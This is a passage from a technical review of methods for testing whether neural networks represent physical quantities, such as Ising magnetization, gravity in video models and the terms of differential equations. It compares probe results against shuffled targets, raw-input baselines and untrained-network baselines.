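Shuffling also makes the target much rougher than any physical quantity. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that take a position $x$ and a time $t$ and output the solution of a differential equation. They compared internal features of these networks with physical fields, such as the steepness of a shock wave, and tried shuffling each field across the grid points as a control. Every field matched the features more closely than its shuffled versions did, by more than five standard deviations (a permutation Z above 5).

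That is unsurprising, because both the features and the fields vary smoothly with $x$ and $t$, and smooth functions often correlate. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, $x$ and $x^3$ have a correlation of 0.92. On the 4,000 grid points in their held-out set, the correlation between a feature and a shuffled field has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4000}\approx0.016$, so a correlation of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. Patil and colleagues dropped the shuffle and compared their networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations.

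Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode slow signals from the brain. Electrodes shift during a recording, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that this drift can produce apparently significant correlations between unrelated signals. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* decodes a slowly changing expectation about where a stimulus will appear, and reports that cross-validation alone does not prevent false positives. For each session, the paper generates 1,000 artificial sessions from the random process used in the real experiment, computes the expectation for each, and tries to decode it from the real neural activity. The mouse never experienced the artificial sessions, so any success comes from drift. The paper then subtracts the median of these scores from the $R^2$ for the real session, which gives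 a selectivity relative to a control target with realistic statistics.

The equivalent for Monte Carlo data is to take the magnetization from an independent run at the same temperature and pair it, snapshot by snapshot, with the activations from the first run. This target drifts as slowly as the real one. Another method, which needs no second run, is to shift the true series by a random offset and wrap the end around to the beginning. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* used such circular shifts after unstructured shuffling had failed to remove spurious slow correlations, though it notes that they may be too strict if the slow changes are themselves of interest.

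A target with a value at every point in space, such as the local energy, needs a random control map with the same spatial correlations. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* explains that nearby places resemble each other, so a map has fewer independent values than points. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* shuffles a brain map, smooths it, and rescales it until differences between values grow with distance as they did in the original. It then replaces the new values with the original ones, matched by rank. The resulting map has the original values in a random arrangement that is nearly as smooth.

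*Weight-Space Physics* (2026) trains an encoder to recover the two coupling constants of a lattice field theory from the weights of networks fine-tuned at 361 settings. When the settings were completely shuffled, the encoder still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.97 during training but only 0.08 to 0.10 against the true couplings. Two further controls swap each setting only with one of its 5 or 25 nearest neighbours. These swaps preserve the coarse layout, so an encoder that tracks only a setting's approximate position should lose little accuracy.

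### The signed magnetization

The magnetization is a single number for each configuration, so smoothness here means that similar configurations have similar values. Reversing one spin changes $m$ by $2/N$. A random target with exactly this property is

$$m_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i s_i ,$$

where each $\tau_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, drawn at random once and then kept for all configurations. Like $m$, it is a sum of all the spins with weights of equal size, and it changes sign when every spin flips. Because it is a fixed function of the configuration, a probe can learn it and apply it to new data. A network trained on a ferromagnet has no reason to single it out. The matching controls for the even quantities are $|m_\tau|$ for $|m|$ and $-\sum\tau_i\tau_j s_i s_j$, summed over neighbours, for the energy.

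There should be as many $+1$ signs as $-1$. Otherwise, $m_\tau$ contains the real magnetization $m$ multiplied by the average sign $\bar\tau$. This average is typically only about $1/64$, but $m$ fluctuates so much more than the rest of the sum that the term still matters. For independently drawn signs, the expected variance of $m_\tau$ is $1/N$, and the part due to $m$ is $\langle m^2\rangle/N$, where the angle brackets mean an average over configurations. At the critical temperature $\langle m^2\rangle\approx0.39$ on this lattice, so on average 39% of the control target's variance would come from the quantity it is supposed to control for, and at low temperatures nearly all of it would.

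With enough data, the control gives a sensible selectivity of zero on the raw spins. Both $m$ and $m_\tau$ are linear in the spins, so least squares on more than 4,097 sufficiently varied configurations finds the weights $1/N$ and $\tau_i/N$ exactly, and both targets reach an $R^2$ of 1. Shuffled labels gave a selectivity of 1 for the same spins.

With few configurations the result changes. Take $n=100$ configurations at the critical temperature, half of them flipped so that the sample is symmetric. Least squares then returns the projection of the true weights onto the space that the 100 configurations span. For $m$ the true weights are equal at every site, and the weighted average

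$$\frac{\sum_k m^{(k)} s^{(k)}}{\sum_k (m^{(k)})^2}$$

lies in that space. It equals 1 at every site plus an error with a mean square of about $(1-\langle m^2\rangle)/(n\langle m^2\rangle) \approx 0.61/39 \approx 0.016$. The space therefore contains at least 98% of the squared length of the weight vector for $m$. A random pattern of signs has no such advantage, and a space of 100 dimensions out of 4096 contains on average only 2.4% of its squared length.

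The gap in $R^2$ depends on how the variance of the spins is distributed. On a lattice with wrapped edges, the correlation between two spins depends only on their separation, so the independent directions of variation are waves across the lattice, and $m$ measures the uniform one. That direction has 39% of the total variance. The exact results in Salas and Sokal (1999), *Universal Amplitude Ratios in the Critical Two-Dimensional Ising Model on a Torus*, give it about 33 times the variance of the next direction. The small error in the weights for $m$ falls mostly on directions that hardly vary, so $R^2$ is above 0.999. For $m_\tau$, the probe learns little beyond the longest waves, and a rough estimate from the decay of the variance with wavelength puts $R^2$ below 0.2.

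The probe thus has a selectivity of at least 0.8 even without a network, only because $m$ dominates the variance of the data. Researchers with few samples should run the same comparison on the raw spins, with the same number of configurations, before concluding that a network is biased toward $m$.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect, because reading a quantity from a direction with little variance requires large weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, separate the two properties by also predicting the activations from the quantity. They trained networks to recover two hidden coordinates from a scrambled input. A linear readout had an $R^2$ of 1.000 whether or not training penalised large weights, but the coordinates explained 99.35% of the variance of the activations with the penalty and 78.41% without it. By the same measure,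 $m$ would already explain 39% of the variance of the raw critical spins.

A network's design can also produce high selectivity on its activations. Even before training, a network that averages over the lattice discards the positions of the spins, which are needed to compute $m_\tau$ but not $m$.

### The random-gauge test

The random signs can go into the data instead of the target. *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter* (Morishita and Todo, 2021) responds to work by Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya, in which networks trained only to estimate temperature came to represent the magnetization or the energy internally. Morishita and Todo suspected that the ferromagnet made this too easy, because both quantities are so obviously connected to the spins.

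They drew one set of random signs $\tau$, called a gauge, and replaced every spin $s_i$ in every configuration by $s_i' = \tau_i s_i$. The energy in the new variables is

$$E = -\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle}\tau_i\tau_j s_i' s_j',$$

which has the same value as before for each configuration, so the critical temperature is unchanged. But a cold lattice now looks like random noise, and the plain average of the new spins no longer distinguishes the phases. The order parameter is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\tau_i s_i'$, the signed magnetization of the new spins. A single configuration is useless to someone who does not know the gauge, because under random signs all configurations are equally likely at every temperature. The network has to find $\tau$ from what the configurations have in common.

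The data were 64 by 64 lattices at nine temperatures, with 2,000 training and 400 test configurations at each. Eight temperatures were above $T_c$ and one was slightly below it. Morishita and Todo left out colder lattices because they would have been nearly identical to the gauge. The task was to identify each lattice's temperature. Guessing gives 11.1% accuracy, and the overlap between neighbouring temperatures limits any method to 99.2%.

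The fully connected network had only three hidden units, each with one weight for every site. The convolutional network applied eight filters of 2 by 2 sites across the lattice, followed by ReLU. A dense layer then combined all the filter outputs into two numbers, with a separate weight for every filter at every site. Morishita and Todo trained each network 1,000 times with different gauges and starting weights. The mean accuracies were:

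| Training data | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnet | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| One random gauge | 21.5% | 94.2% |
| Two random gauges | 18.6% | 89.4% |

On the ferromagnet, two of the three hidden units in the fully connected network had weights of a single sign, so they added up the spins, while the third supplied a constant. On the random-gauge data, the weights of two units took on the pattern of $\tau$, and their activations followed the signed magnetization. Morishita and Todo read the gauge from the weights by subtracting one unit's weights from the other's and taking the sign at each site. In more than 75% of the trials, all 4096 signs were correct, up to an overall flip that the data cannot determine. In a small group of trials, about half the signs were wrong, as expected by chance, because training had got stuck and the units did not track the magnetization.

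The convolutional network computed the energy. With random signs, each filter used only two of its four sites, a pair of neighbours. The dense weight for a filter was negative where the filter's pattern matched the local gauge and positive elsewhere. Morishita and Todo recovered all the products $\tau_i\tau_j$ in more than 90% of the trials by combining the filters and dense weights. Most failures occurred when no filter used a vertical pair or none used a horizontal one.

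In the last experiment, half of the data had one gauge and the other half had a different one. The networks relied on the places where the two gauges agreed. The pattern recovered from the weights correlated with the sum of the gauges at 0.725 on average for the fully connected network and 0.918 for the convolutional one. In the trials where training succeeded, the correlation was almost 1.

Random initial weights would not match 4096 random signs, so training must have produced these patterns. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. The fully connected network's nearly equal accuracies, however, follow from a symmetry. Its hidden units depend only on products of a spin and a weight, so changing the sign of both leaves every output unchanged. The starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and the training method treats the two signs alike. Training on the random-gauge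 data is therefore statistically identical to training on the ferromagnet, so 21.3% and 21.5% can differ only by chance. The equality confirms that such a network has no built-in preference for the uniform sum.

The convolutional network is biased toward treating all positions alike, because it applies the same filters everywhere, but its dense layer can undo this bias. The filters have 32 weights in total and the dense layer has 65,536. Without position-dependent weights, the network could not represent the gauge. An aligned pair of neighbours lowers the energy where $\tau_i\tau_j=1$ and raises it where $\tau_i\tau_j=-1$, and a small shared filter followed by an average over the lattice cannot distinguish the two cases. The 94.2% result therefore does not apply to the many convolutional networks that average in this way, which would fail the test however well they were trained.

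### Temperature as a common cause

The two networks differ so much in accuracy because the convolutional network could compute a configuration's energy and the small fully connected one could not. At any given temperature, configurations with the same energy are equally probable. Basu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine learning of Ising criticality with spin-shuffling* that energy is therefore the only information any method can use to infer a configuration's temperature.

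In a sample from a range of temperatures, a network that encodes only the energy will therefore appear to encode $|m|$ as well. A readout that knows nothing except the temperature reaches

$$R^2_T = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,|m|\mid T\,]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(|m|)} .$$

Suppose half of the configurations are at $T=1$ and the other half are completely random. The average of $|m|$ is 0.999 in the cold half and 0.012 in the hot half, with standard deviations of about 0.0006 and 0.009. Knowing only whether a configuration is hot or cold then predicts $|m|$ with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. A sweep with many temperatures near $T_c$ leaves more variation for a probe to explain, but $R^2_T$, which is trivial to compute, can still be high.

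A suitable control shuffles the values of $|m|$ only among configurations at the same temperature, as the chain-of-thought study shuffled labels only within each position. A probe that relies only on the temperature then scores the same on the real and the shuffled values.

Fitting and scoring the probe at one temperature is simpler still. The best choice is near $T_c$, because $|m|$ hardly varies in very cold or very hot lattices. Salas and Sokal's value of 1.168 for $\langle m^4\rangle/\langle m^2\rangle^2$ at the critical point means that $m^2$ has a standard deviation of 41% of its mean, which is ample variation for a probe to predict. Even there, strongly magnetized configurations tend to have lower energy, so a probe could predict $|m|$ from the energy. Conditional probing with the energy as the baseline can rule this out.

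Basu and colleagues separated the magnetization from the energy by shuffling the spins among the sites, using a new permutation for each configuration. Shuffling preserves the magnetization but removes the correlations between neighbours, except for those the magnetization itself implies. Applying the same permutation to every configuration would move the correlations without destroying them.

A four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network were trained to tell the ordered from the disordered phase on 40 by 40 lattices at temperatures away from $T_c$, then tested near it. Shuffling the spins within each test configuration lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 87.7% to 87.3% and the convolutional network's from 86.3% to 80.8%. A classifier that received only the magnetization reached 88.2%. The fully connected network evidently relied on little besides the magnetization,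 while the convolutional network also used local correlations.

The same shuffle can test whether a probe infers $|m|$ from the energy. If a probe fitted to normal configurations still predicts $|m|$ correctly on shuffled ones, it does not. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, since the network was not trained on shuffled configurations.

Basu and colleagues then used shuffling to keep networks from relying on magnetization. The new task was to recognise configurations from the critical region, and the training data included shuffled copies labelled as non-critical. A configuration and its shuffled copy have the same magnetization but can have different labels, so a network can no longer solve the task using magnetization alone. A four-layer fully connected network trained this way gave shuffled configurations almost no probability of being critical and still recognised the unshuffled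 critical ones.

Basu and colleagues concluded that their network had learned long-range correlations, but shuffling the spins also changes the energy. Near the critical point, the average product of two neighbouring spins is about 0.7, and after a shuffle it falls to about $m^2$, which averages 0.43 on this lattice. A network that measured only neighbouring pairs could detect this change. The better evidence is that their network also found the critical region when they added a coupling between diagonal neighbours, where a classifier given only the energy and magnetization did worse. A convolutional network with the same training did less well as the diagonal coupling grew, and it found no critical region when that coupling was almost the only one. Basu and colleagues suspect that it had learned the local features of the original lattice too well.

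## How much do the raw input and an untrained network already give?

A control task changes only the probe's target, whereas two other baselines change only the data the probe is trained on. The input baseline trains the probe on the network's raw input, and the untrained-network baseline trains it on the activations of a network with the same architecture and random weights. Training has produced a quantity in a layer only if the probe predicts it better from the trained network's activations than in either baseline.

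### Magnetization without a network

A linear probe needs known values of $m$ to find $m$ in the raw spins, but principal component analysis does not. It finds the unit vector $u$ along which the variance $u\cdot Cu$ is largest, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the spins, with entries $C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[s_i s_j]$ in a symmetric sample. This vector is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue.

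The correlation between two spins depends only on their separation, so every row of $C$ has the same sum, $N\langle m^2\rangle$. The uniform vector $u = (1,\dots,1)/\sqrt N$ is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $N\langle m^2\rangle$. In a ferromagnet no correlation is negative, and a matrix without negative entries has no eigenvalue above its largest row sum, so no eigenvalue of $C$ exceeds that of $u$. The first principal component is thus $u\cdot s = \sqrt N\, m$, the magnetization up to a constant.

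Alamino (2024), in *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, credits Wang with first using the method this way. When plotted along the first two components, the configurations form three clusters: magnetized up, magnetized down and disordered.

Alamino also trained a classifier with no hidden layer, in which the probability that a configuration is ordered is $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot s + w_0)})$. The training temperatures ran from 0.05 to 1 and from 4 to 5, far from $T_c$ on either side. On the square lattice, the average probability fell below one half at a temperature of 2.260 ± 0.056, where the exact $T_c$ is 2.269. The classifier also gave 3.573 ± 0.072 on the triangular lattice (exact value 3.641) and 1.538 ± 0.035 on the hexagonal one (1.518). It was clearly off only on the three-dimensional cubic lattice, with 4.311 ± 0.073 against a known value of 4.511.

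This is a useful baseline for the early work that Ma and colleagues reviewed, in which a larger network's estimates also transferred from square to triangular lattices. Such transfer does not require a hidden layer. However, Alamino made the problem easier by starting every simulation with all spins up, so nearly all cold lattices had a positive magnetization. A linear classifier fails on a symmetric sample because $s$ and $-s$ have the same label, but Kim and Kim had already proved that two hidden units are enough in that case.

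### Gravity in video models

Most physical quantities are harder to read from the input than $m$. To find the strength of gravity in a video of a flying ball, for example, you have to compare the ball's position in several frames. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) looked for such quantities in three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a compressed video and generate new videos by starting from pure noise.

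Kneifl and colleagues simulated 200 videos of each of three scenes: a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball in flight under gravity that varied from video to video.

1. They compressed each video with the model's own encoder and added noise at one of six levels, with signal-to-noise ratios from −40 to +16 decibels. At 0 decibels the signal and the noise are equally strong, and at −40 the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal.
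2. They ran the model's transformer once on the noisy video, with the clean first frame as an additional input, and recorded the activations, which belong to small patches of the video.
3. They averaged the activations over a disc of 1.5 times the ball's radius that followed the ball and covered 1–2% of the patches. For quantities that stay constant throughout a video, such as gravity, they also averaged over time.
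4. They fitted a ridge regression to the averages and scored it on held-out videos.

The input baseline puts the noisy compressed video and the first frame through the same averaging and regression as the activations. At −40 decibels, this baseline was at chance for every quantity, while regression on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX already recovered the rolling ball's speed and direction accurately. At +16 decibels, the cleanest input, the activations of all three models still beat the baseline by 0.40 to 0.69 in $R^2$ for gravity and launch angle. For the angle at which two balls approached each other, the activations beat the baseline by 0.47 in Wan and 0.30 in CogVideoX, but were 0.05 worse than the baseline in Open-Sora.

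Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the physical information instead of taking it from the input. In the terms of usable information, it makes gravity easier for a linear probe to read. But how much easier depends on the averaging, as their results for Wan at 0 decibels show:

| Quantity | Activations, disc | Input, disc | Activations, whole frame | Input, whole frame |
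|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Radius of the rolling ball | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The ball's radius is visible in every frame, and a probe on the input's whole-frame average predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.94. Averaging the input over the disc instead lowers the score to 0.31, probably because the disc grows with the ball, so the average hides the ball's size. The network's 0.68 margin over the input for radius therefore comes mostly from averaging over the disc.

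The input baseline has a similar problem with gravity, which shows in the order of the ball's positions. Averaging the input over time removes that order, whereas the transformer combines information from different frames before the averaging. A stronger baseline would use the ball's position in each frame, which Kneifl and colleagues already needed to place the disc. The change in the ball's vertical speed from one frame to the next is proportional to gravity, so a linear probe on these positions should recover gravity almost exactly.

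The study has a shuffled-label control, with a mean $R^2$ of −0.056, but no untrained-network baseline. A transformer with random weights also mixes information between frames, so the margins over the input may not come from training. In the RigidBench study, for example, a linear probe recovered some information about an object's position from the random network.

An untrained baseline is also needed because the probe averages activations over a disc that moves with the ball. If the activations contain any trace of where a patch lies in the frame, that average reveals where the ball went. When Kneifl and colleagues moved the disc along the mirror image of the ball's path, away from the ball, the probe still recovered some information about direction. Applying the same moving disc to an untrained transformer would measure how much of the score comes from this leak. Training probably accounts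 for much of what the probes find at high noise, since random weights are not tuned to pick out a faint ball, but confirming this would require the untrained baseline.

### Why random weights are enough

Random layers tend to preserve whatever varies most in their input. Take $h$ units that compute $a_j = w_j\cdot s$ from an Ising configuration, with each weight drawn from a normal distribution of variance $1/N$. Splitting each spin into the magnetization and a remainder, $s_i = m + r_i$, gives

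$$a_j = g_j\, m + w_j\cdot r, \qquad g_j = \sum_i w_{ji},$$

where $g_j$ has a variance of 1. Every unit is a noisy measurement of $m$. At the critical temperature, the part due to $m$ has an average variance of 0.39 and the noise has 0.61. Given enough configurations, a linear probe that combines all the units reaches roughly

$$R^2 \approx \frac{0.39\,h}{0.39\,h + 0.61},$$

which is about 0.98 for 100 units.

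With ReLU units, a linear probe can also approximate $|m|$, which it cannot do at all from the raw spins. Units whose weights happen to have a large positive sum respond strongly to lattices whose spins mostly point up, and units with a large negative sum respond strongly when most spins point down. The probe gives both kinds of unit more weight than the other units.

A general result covers far more than the magnetization. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ is a measure of how similar two inputs are, and for many random layers the product $f(x)\cdot f(x')$ of the activations approaches such a kernel as the width $d$ grows. Suppose a quantity $z$ is a weighted sum of similarities to some fixed inputs $x_i$. Then

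$$z(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(x,x_i) \approx \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i f(x_i)\Big)\cdot f(x),$$

and the right-hand side is a linear probe on the random activations. Such sums and their limits make up the kernel's function space, which for common kernels includes a very wide range of smooth functions. The proposition in Kutluozen and colleagues says that if every coordinate of $z$ belongs to this space, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a width beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some matrix $W$ satisfies

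$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f_{\mathrm{rand}}(x) - z(x)\rVert^2 \le \epsilon .$$

The proposition does not specify the width required or the number of examples a probe needs to find $W$. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore included untrained ReLU networks in their simulation. The scrambled input consists of 256 fixed random cosines of two hidden coordinates. A linear probe on an untrained network's output recovered both coordinates with an $R^2$ near 1 once the width reached about 100.

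On images, random weights did less well. Kutluozen and colleagues compared DINOv3, a vision transformer with 768 activations at its output, with an untrained copy on the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average $R^2$ was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. But all these probes used the same fixed ridge penalty, which disadvantaged the untrained network because its activations vary less and so need larger probe weights. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the untrained score rose to 0.66. Much of the apparent benefit of training had therefore come from the penalty, although a clear gap remained for the animals, which are small.

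### Reverse predictivity and related diagnostics

If random features give high scores so easily, we can infer little from a good probe score about how a network organises its activations. The quantity might dominate the activations, or it might be one of many things that a probe could read from them. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements to distinguish these cases.

*Reverse predictivity* is the measure from their weight-penalty experiment, the share of the variance of the activations $f$ that the quantities $z$ explain linearly:

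$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\mu}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2} \;\le\; C_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Here $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations, and $r$ is the number of linearly independent quantities in $z$. Because $r$ quantities cannot explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components, the ratio $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}/C_r$ is easier to compare between networks than $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$ alone.

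*Spectral concentration* measures whether the leading components are themselves linear functions of $z$. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th principal component and $R^2(p_i\mid z)$ is the share of its variance that $z$ explains linearly, then

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac1r\sum_{i\le r} R^2(p_i\mid z).$$

*Out-of-distribution generalization* is the score of a probe $(w,c)$ fitted under one condition $A$ and tested under another condition $B$:

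$$R^2_{A\to B} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\,(z - w\cdot f - c)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_B(z)} .$$

In the simulation, reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2 for wide random networks, far below its value for trained networks. It was 0.18 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Probes were also fitted to scenes in one drawing style and tested on another, with the activations centred separately for each style. Their average correlation with the true positions was 0.65 on the pretrained network and 0.23 on the untrained one. But on two standard sets of test images, the pretrained network had a higher probe score and lower reverse predictivity than the untrained one. The untrained activations varied in only a few directions on those images, so a few quantities could easily explain much of their variance.

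These measurements need baselines too, because the raw spins of the Ising model already reach the highest possible value on all three before any network has processed them. At the critical temperature, $m$ explains 39% of the spins' variance, which equals the ceiling $C_1$ because the first principal component is the magnetization. For the same reason, spectral concentration is exactly 1. A probe with weights $1/N$ also recovers $m$ at every temperature.

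### An untrained drug-design network

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, ran both baselines on SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Training rewarded it for molecules with high drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties. Linear probes on its activations for 32,054 molecules predicted drug-likeness with an $R^2$ of 0.586 and molecular size with an $R^2$ of 0.996. With shuffled labels, the probes scored at chance.

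The input baseline was a linear probe on simple counts and a standard chemical fingerprint, which records the small fragments a molecule contains. It scored 0.612 for drug-likeness, and the network did not beat it by more than 0.036 on any of the eleven properties. When A S and colleagues instead split the data so that the test molecules had ring frameworks absent from the training set, the baseline's score fell to 0.568, slightly below the network's.

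The untrained network had the same architecture and was given the same molecules. Its score for drug-likeness was 0.581, within 0.005 of the trained network's. Training helped most for flexibility, where it raised the score by 0.036, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size. A S and colleagues no longer had the trained network, only its recorded activations, but they could still run this test because making an untrained copy requires only the architecture.

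They used only one random initialisation, so we don't know how much the untrained score varies between initialisations. They also did not repeat the test with the stricter split. Still, a difference of 0.005 is no evidence that training made drug-likeness easier to read. Unlike the untrained network, the trained one can generate drug-like molecules that can be made in a laboratory, so training must have changed something that these probes do not measure.

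### Networks trained on differential equations

In PhysSAE, Patil and colleagues found quantities that training did make easier to read. Their networks are physics-informed, which means that training makes the output satisfy the differential equation at many points in space and time. One example is Burgers' equation,

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx},$$

where subscripts stand for derivatives. The advection term $u\,u_x$ steepens a wave until it forms a shock, and the diffusion term $\nu u_{xx}$ smooths it out. The network has five hidden layers of 128 units and outputs $u$ as a linear function of the last layer.

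In this design, any field computed from the network's own output would correlate with the last layer, whether or not the output was correct. To avoid this, Patil and colleagues computed all the target fields from exact solutions or separate numerical solutions.

The untrained networks and those trained on other equations served as *null networks*. Each of the six equations that Patil and colleagues used to develop the method had five untrained networks and 15 trained on the other five equations, three for each. A trained network passed on a field if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' scores. With linear probes, the trained networks passed on 16 of the 25 fields, where chance alone would give one or two. In the network for Burgers' equation, the probe for the steepness $|u_x|$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.850, against a threshold of 0.425.

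A network can pass without having solved its equation. One network failed to learn a fast-moving wave and had a relative error of 0.98, about as bad as outputting zero everywhere. It still passed on three of four fields, with an $R^2$ between 0.16 and 0.20, because the null networks scored lower.

Patil and colleagues then made a timestamped record of five predictions before training networks on three new equations. The main prediction was that probes would recover each term of an equation from the last layer with an $R^2$ at least 0.05 above the threshold, which now came from 23 null networks. They chose equations whose sharp features form or spread over time, because in a wave that travels without changing shape, $u_x$ depends only on $u$, so a network could hardly represent the solution without also representing its slope.

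All five predictions held. The table gives the $R^2$ for each term and the results of a check that Patil and colleagues added afterwards. A probe might be able to work out some terms from $u$ alone if the network represents $u$ accurately, so they also predicted each term from a cubic polynomial in $x$, $t$ and the network's output.

| Equation | Term | Trained network | Null threshold | Polynomial in $x$, $t$ and output |
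|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers | diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The output accounts for most of what the probes find about advection, but much less of what they find about the diffusion terms. The polynomial has 20 coefficients and the probe has 128 weights, so the comparison somewhat favours the probe. As predicted, the result for the size of the solution, $|u|$, did not exceed the threshold by 0.05 for any of the three equations, because every network represents it well.

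These results are strong evidence that training made the diffusion terms readable. Patil and colleagues go further and conclude that a trained network represents the individual terms of its own equation, but a simpler explanation is possible. To fit a sharp front, a network needs units that change quickly near it, and a probe can combine such units into almost any function that is sharp in the same place. The fields $|u_x|$ and $|u_{xx}|$, which are not terms of the equations, also passed for all three. A made-up field with a sharp feature at the front would be a good control task.

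Patil and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which give PhysSAE its name. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, only some of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature. The best single direction passed the null test for 13 of the 25 fields, three fewer than the probe on the whole layer.

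Sparse autoencoders can also produce artifacts, even though they learn their directions without labels. Patil and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can yield features that score as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained models. Features that people can recognise are therefore no better as evidence of learning than a high probe score, unless they also beat an untrained baseline.

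### Building the untrained baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a study from 2009 that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. For a trained network with probe score $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and $B$ randomised networks with scores $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$, the p-value is

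$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The p-value can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random networks. With the single untrained copy of SynFlowNet, it could not have been below 0.5. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. A researcher who tests 25 quantities and wants to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% needs a p-value of 0.002 for each under a Bonferroni correction, which requires at least 499 random networks. None of them needs training, so this takes little compute for a small network on Ising configurations, but it takes a lot for a video model with 14 billion weights.

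Some familiar findings about the language model BERT were no longer significant when the test compared it with 100 random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the pretrained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for part-of-speech tags did significantly better only at the middle layers.

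The random weights should come from the same distribution as the trained network's initial weights, since the claim is about what training changed. Their scale matters because a $\tanh$ unit with very small weights is almost linear ($\tanh(a)\approx a$ near zero), and a layer of such units gives a linear probe little beyond the input itself. A baseline with unusually small weights would therefore make training look more effective than it was.

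Many convolutional networks include batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using a stored mean and variance. Values stored during training do not suit random weights, so Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, recomputed them for their random layers. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine image networks. The difference between trained and random weights varied between networks.

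Spiridonov and colleagues randomised only part of what training had set, to find out which changes in the weights caused this. Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions (the singular vectors) and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each. Weights with trained directions and random strengths preserved more of the input than fully random weights in 11 of 13 models, while weights with trained strengths and random directions tended to preserve less. A trained layer and a random layer can therefore preserve similar amounts of the input even when training has made two large changes with opposite effects.

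Researchers can also randomise some parts of a network and keep others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this in a test of whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, encodes the latitude and longitude of places. The model's trained word vectors alone give an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowers it to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raise it slightly. If the word vectors had also been randomised, the information they supply would have been attributed to the later layers. For the video models, the equivalent is to randomise the transformer and keep the trained encoder, as the RigidBench study did.

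The same paper lists several other ways to randomise a network, including resetting one block at a time, using partly trained versions, and applying a random rotation $Q$ to the activations. The rotation is no use for testing a linear probe. Since $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h$ and $Qw$ is as long as $w$, ridge regression makes exactly the same predictions on the rotated activations. The rotation can only test claims about individual units.

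### When trained and untrained networks tie

The heat equation, $u_t = u_{xx}$, was the easiest of the problems in PhysSAE. From a bell-shaped start, its solution spreads out smoothly:

$$u(x,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+20t}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-5x^2}{1+20t}\right).$$

The trained networks solved the task with an error of 0.1%, but linear probes beat the null threshold for only one of three fields, and single directions from the sparse autoencoder beat it for none. Probes reached an $R^2$ close to 1 on every network, including the untrained ones, because 128 random units can easily be combined to approximate such a smooth function of two variables. The trained networks therefore could not score much higher than the untrained baseline.

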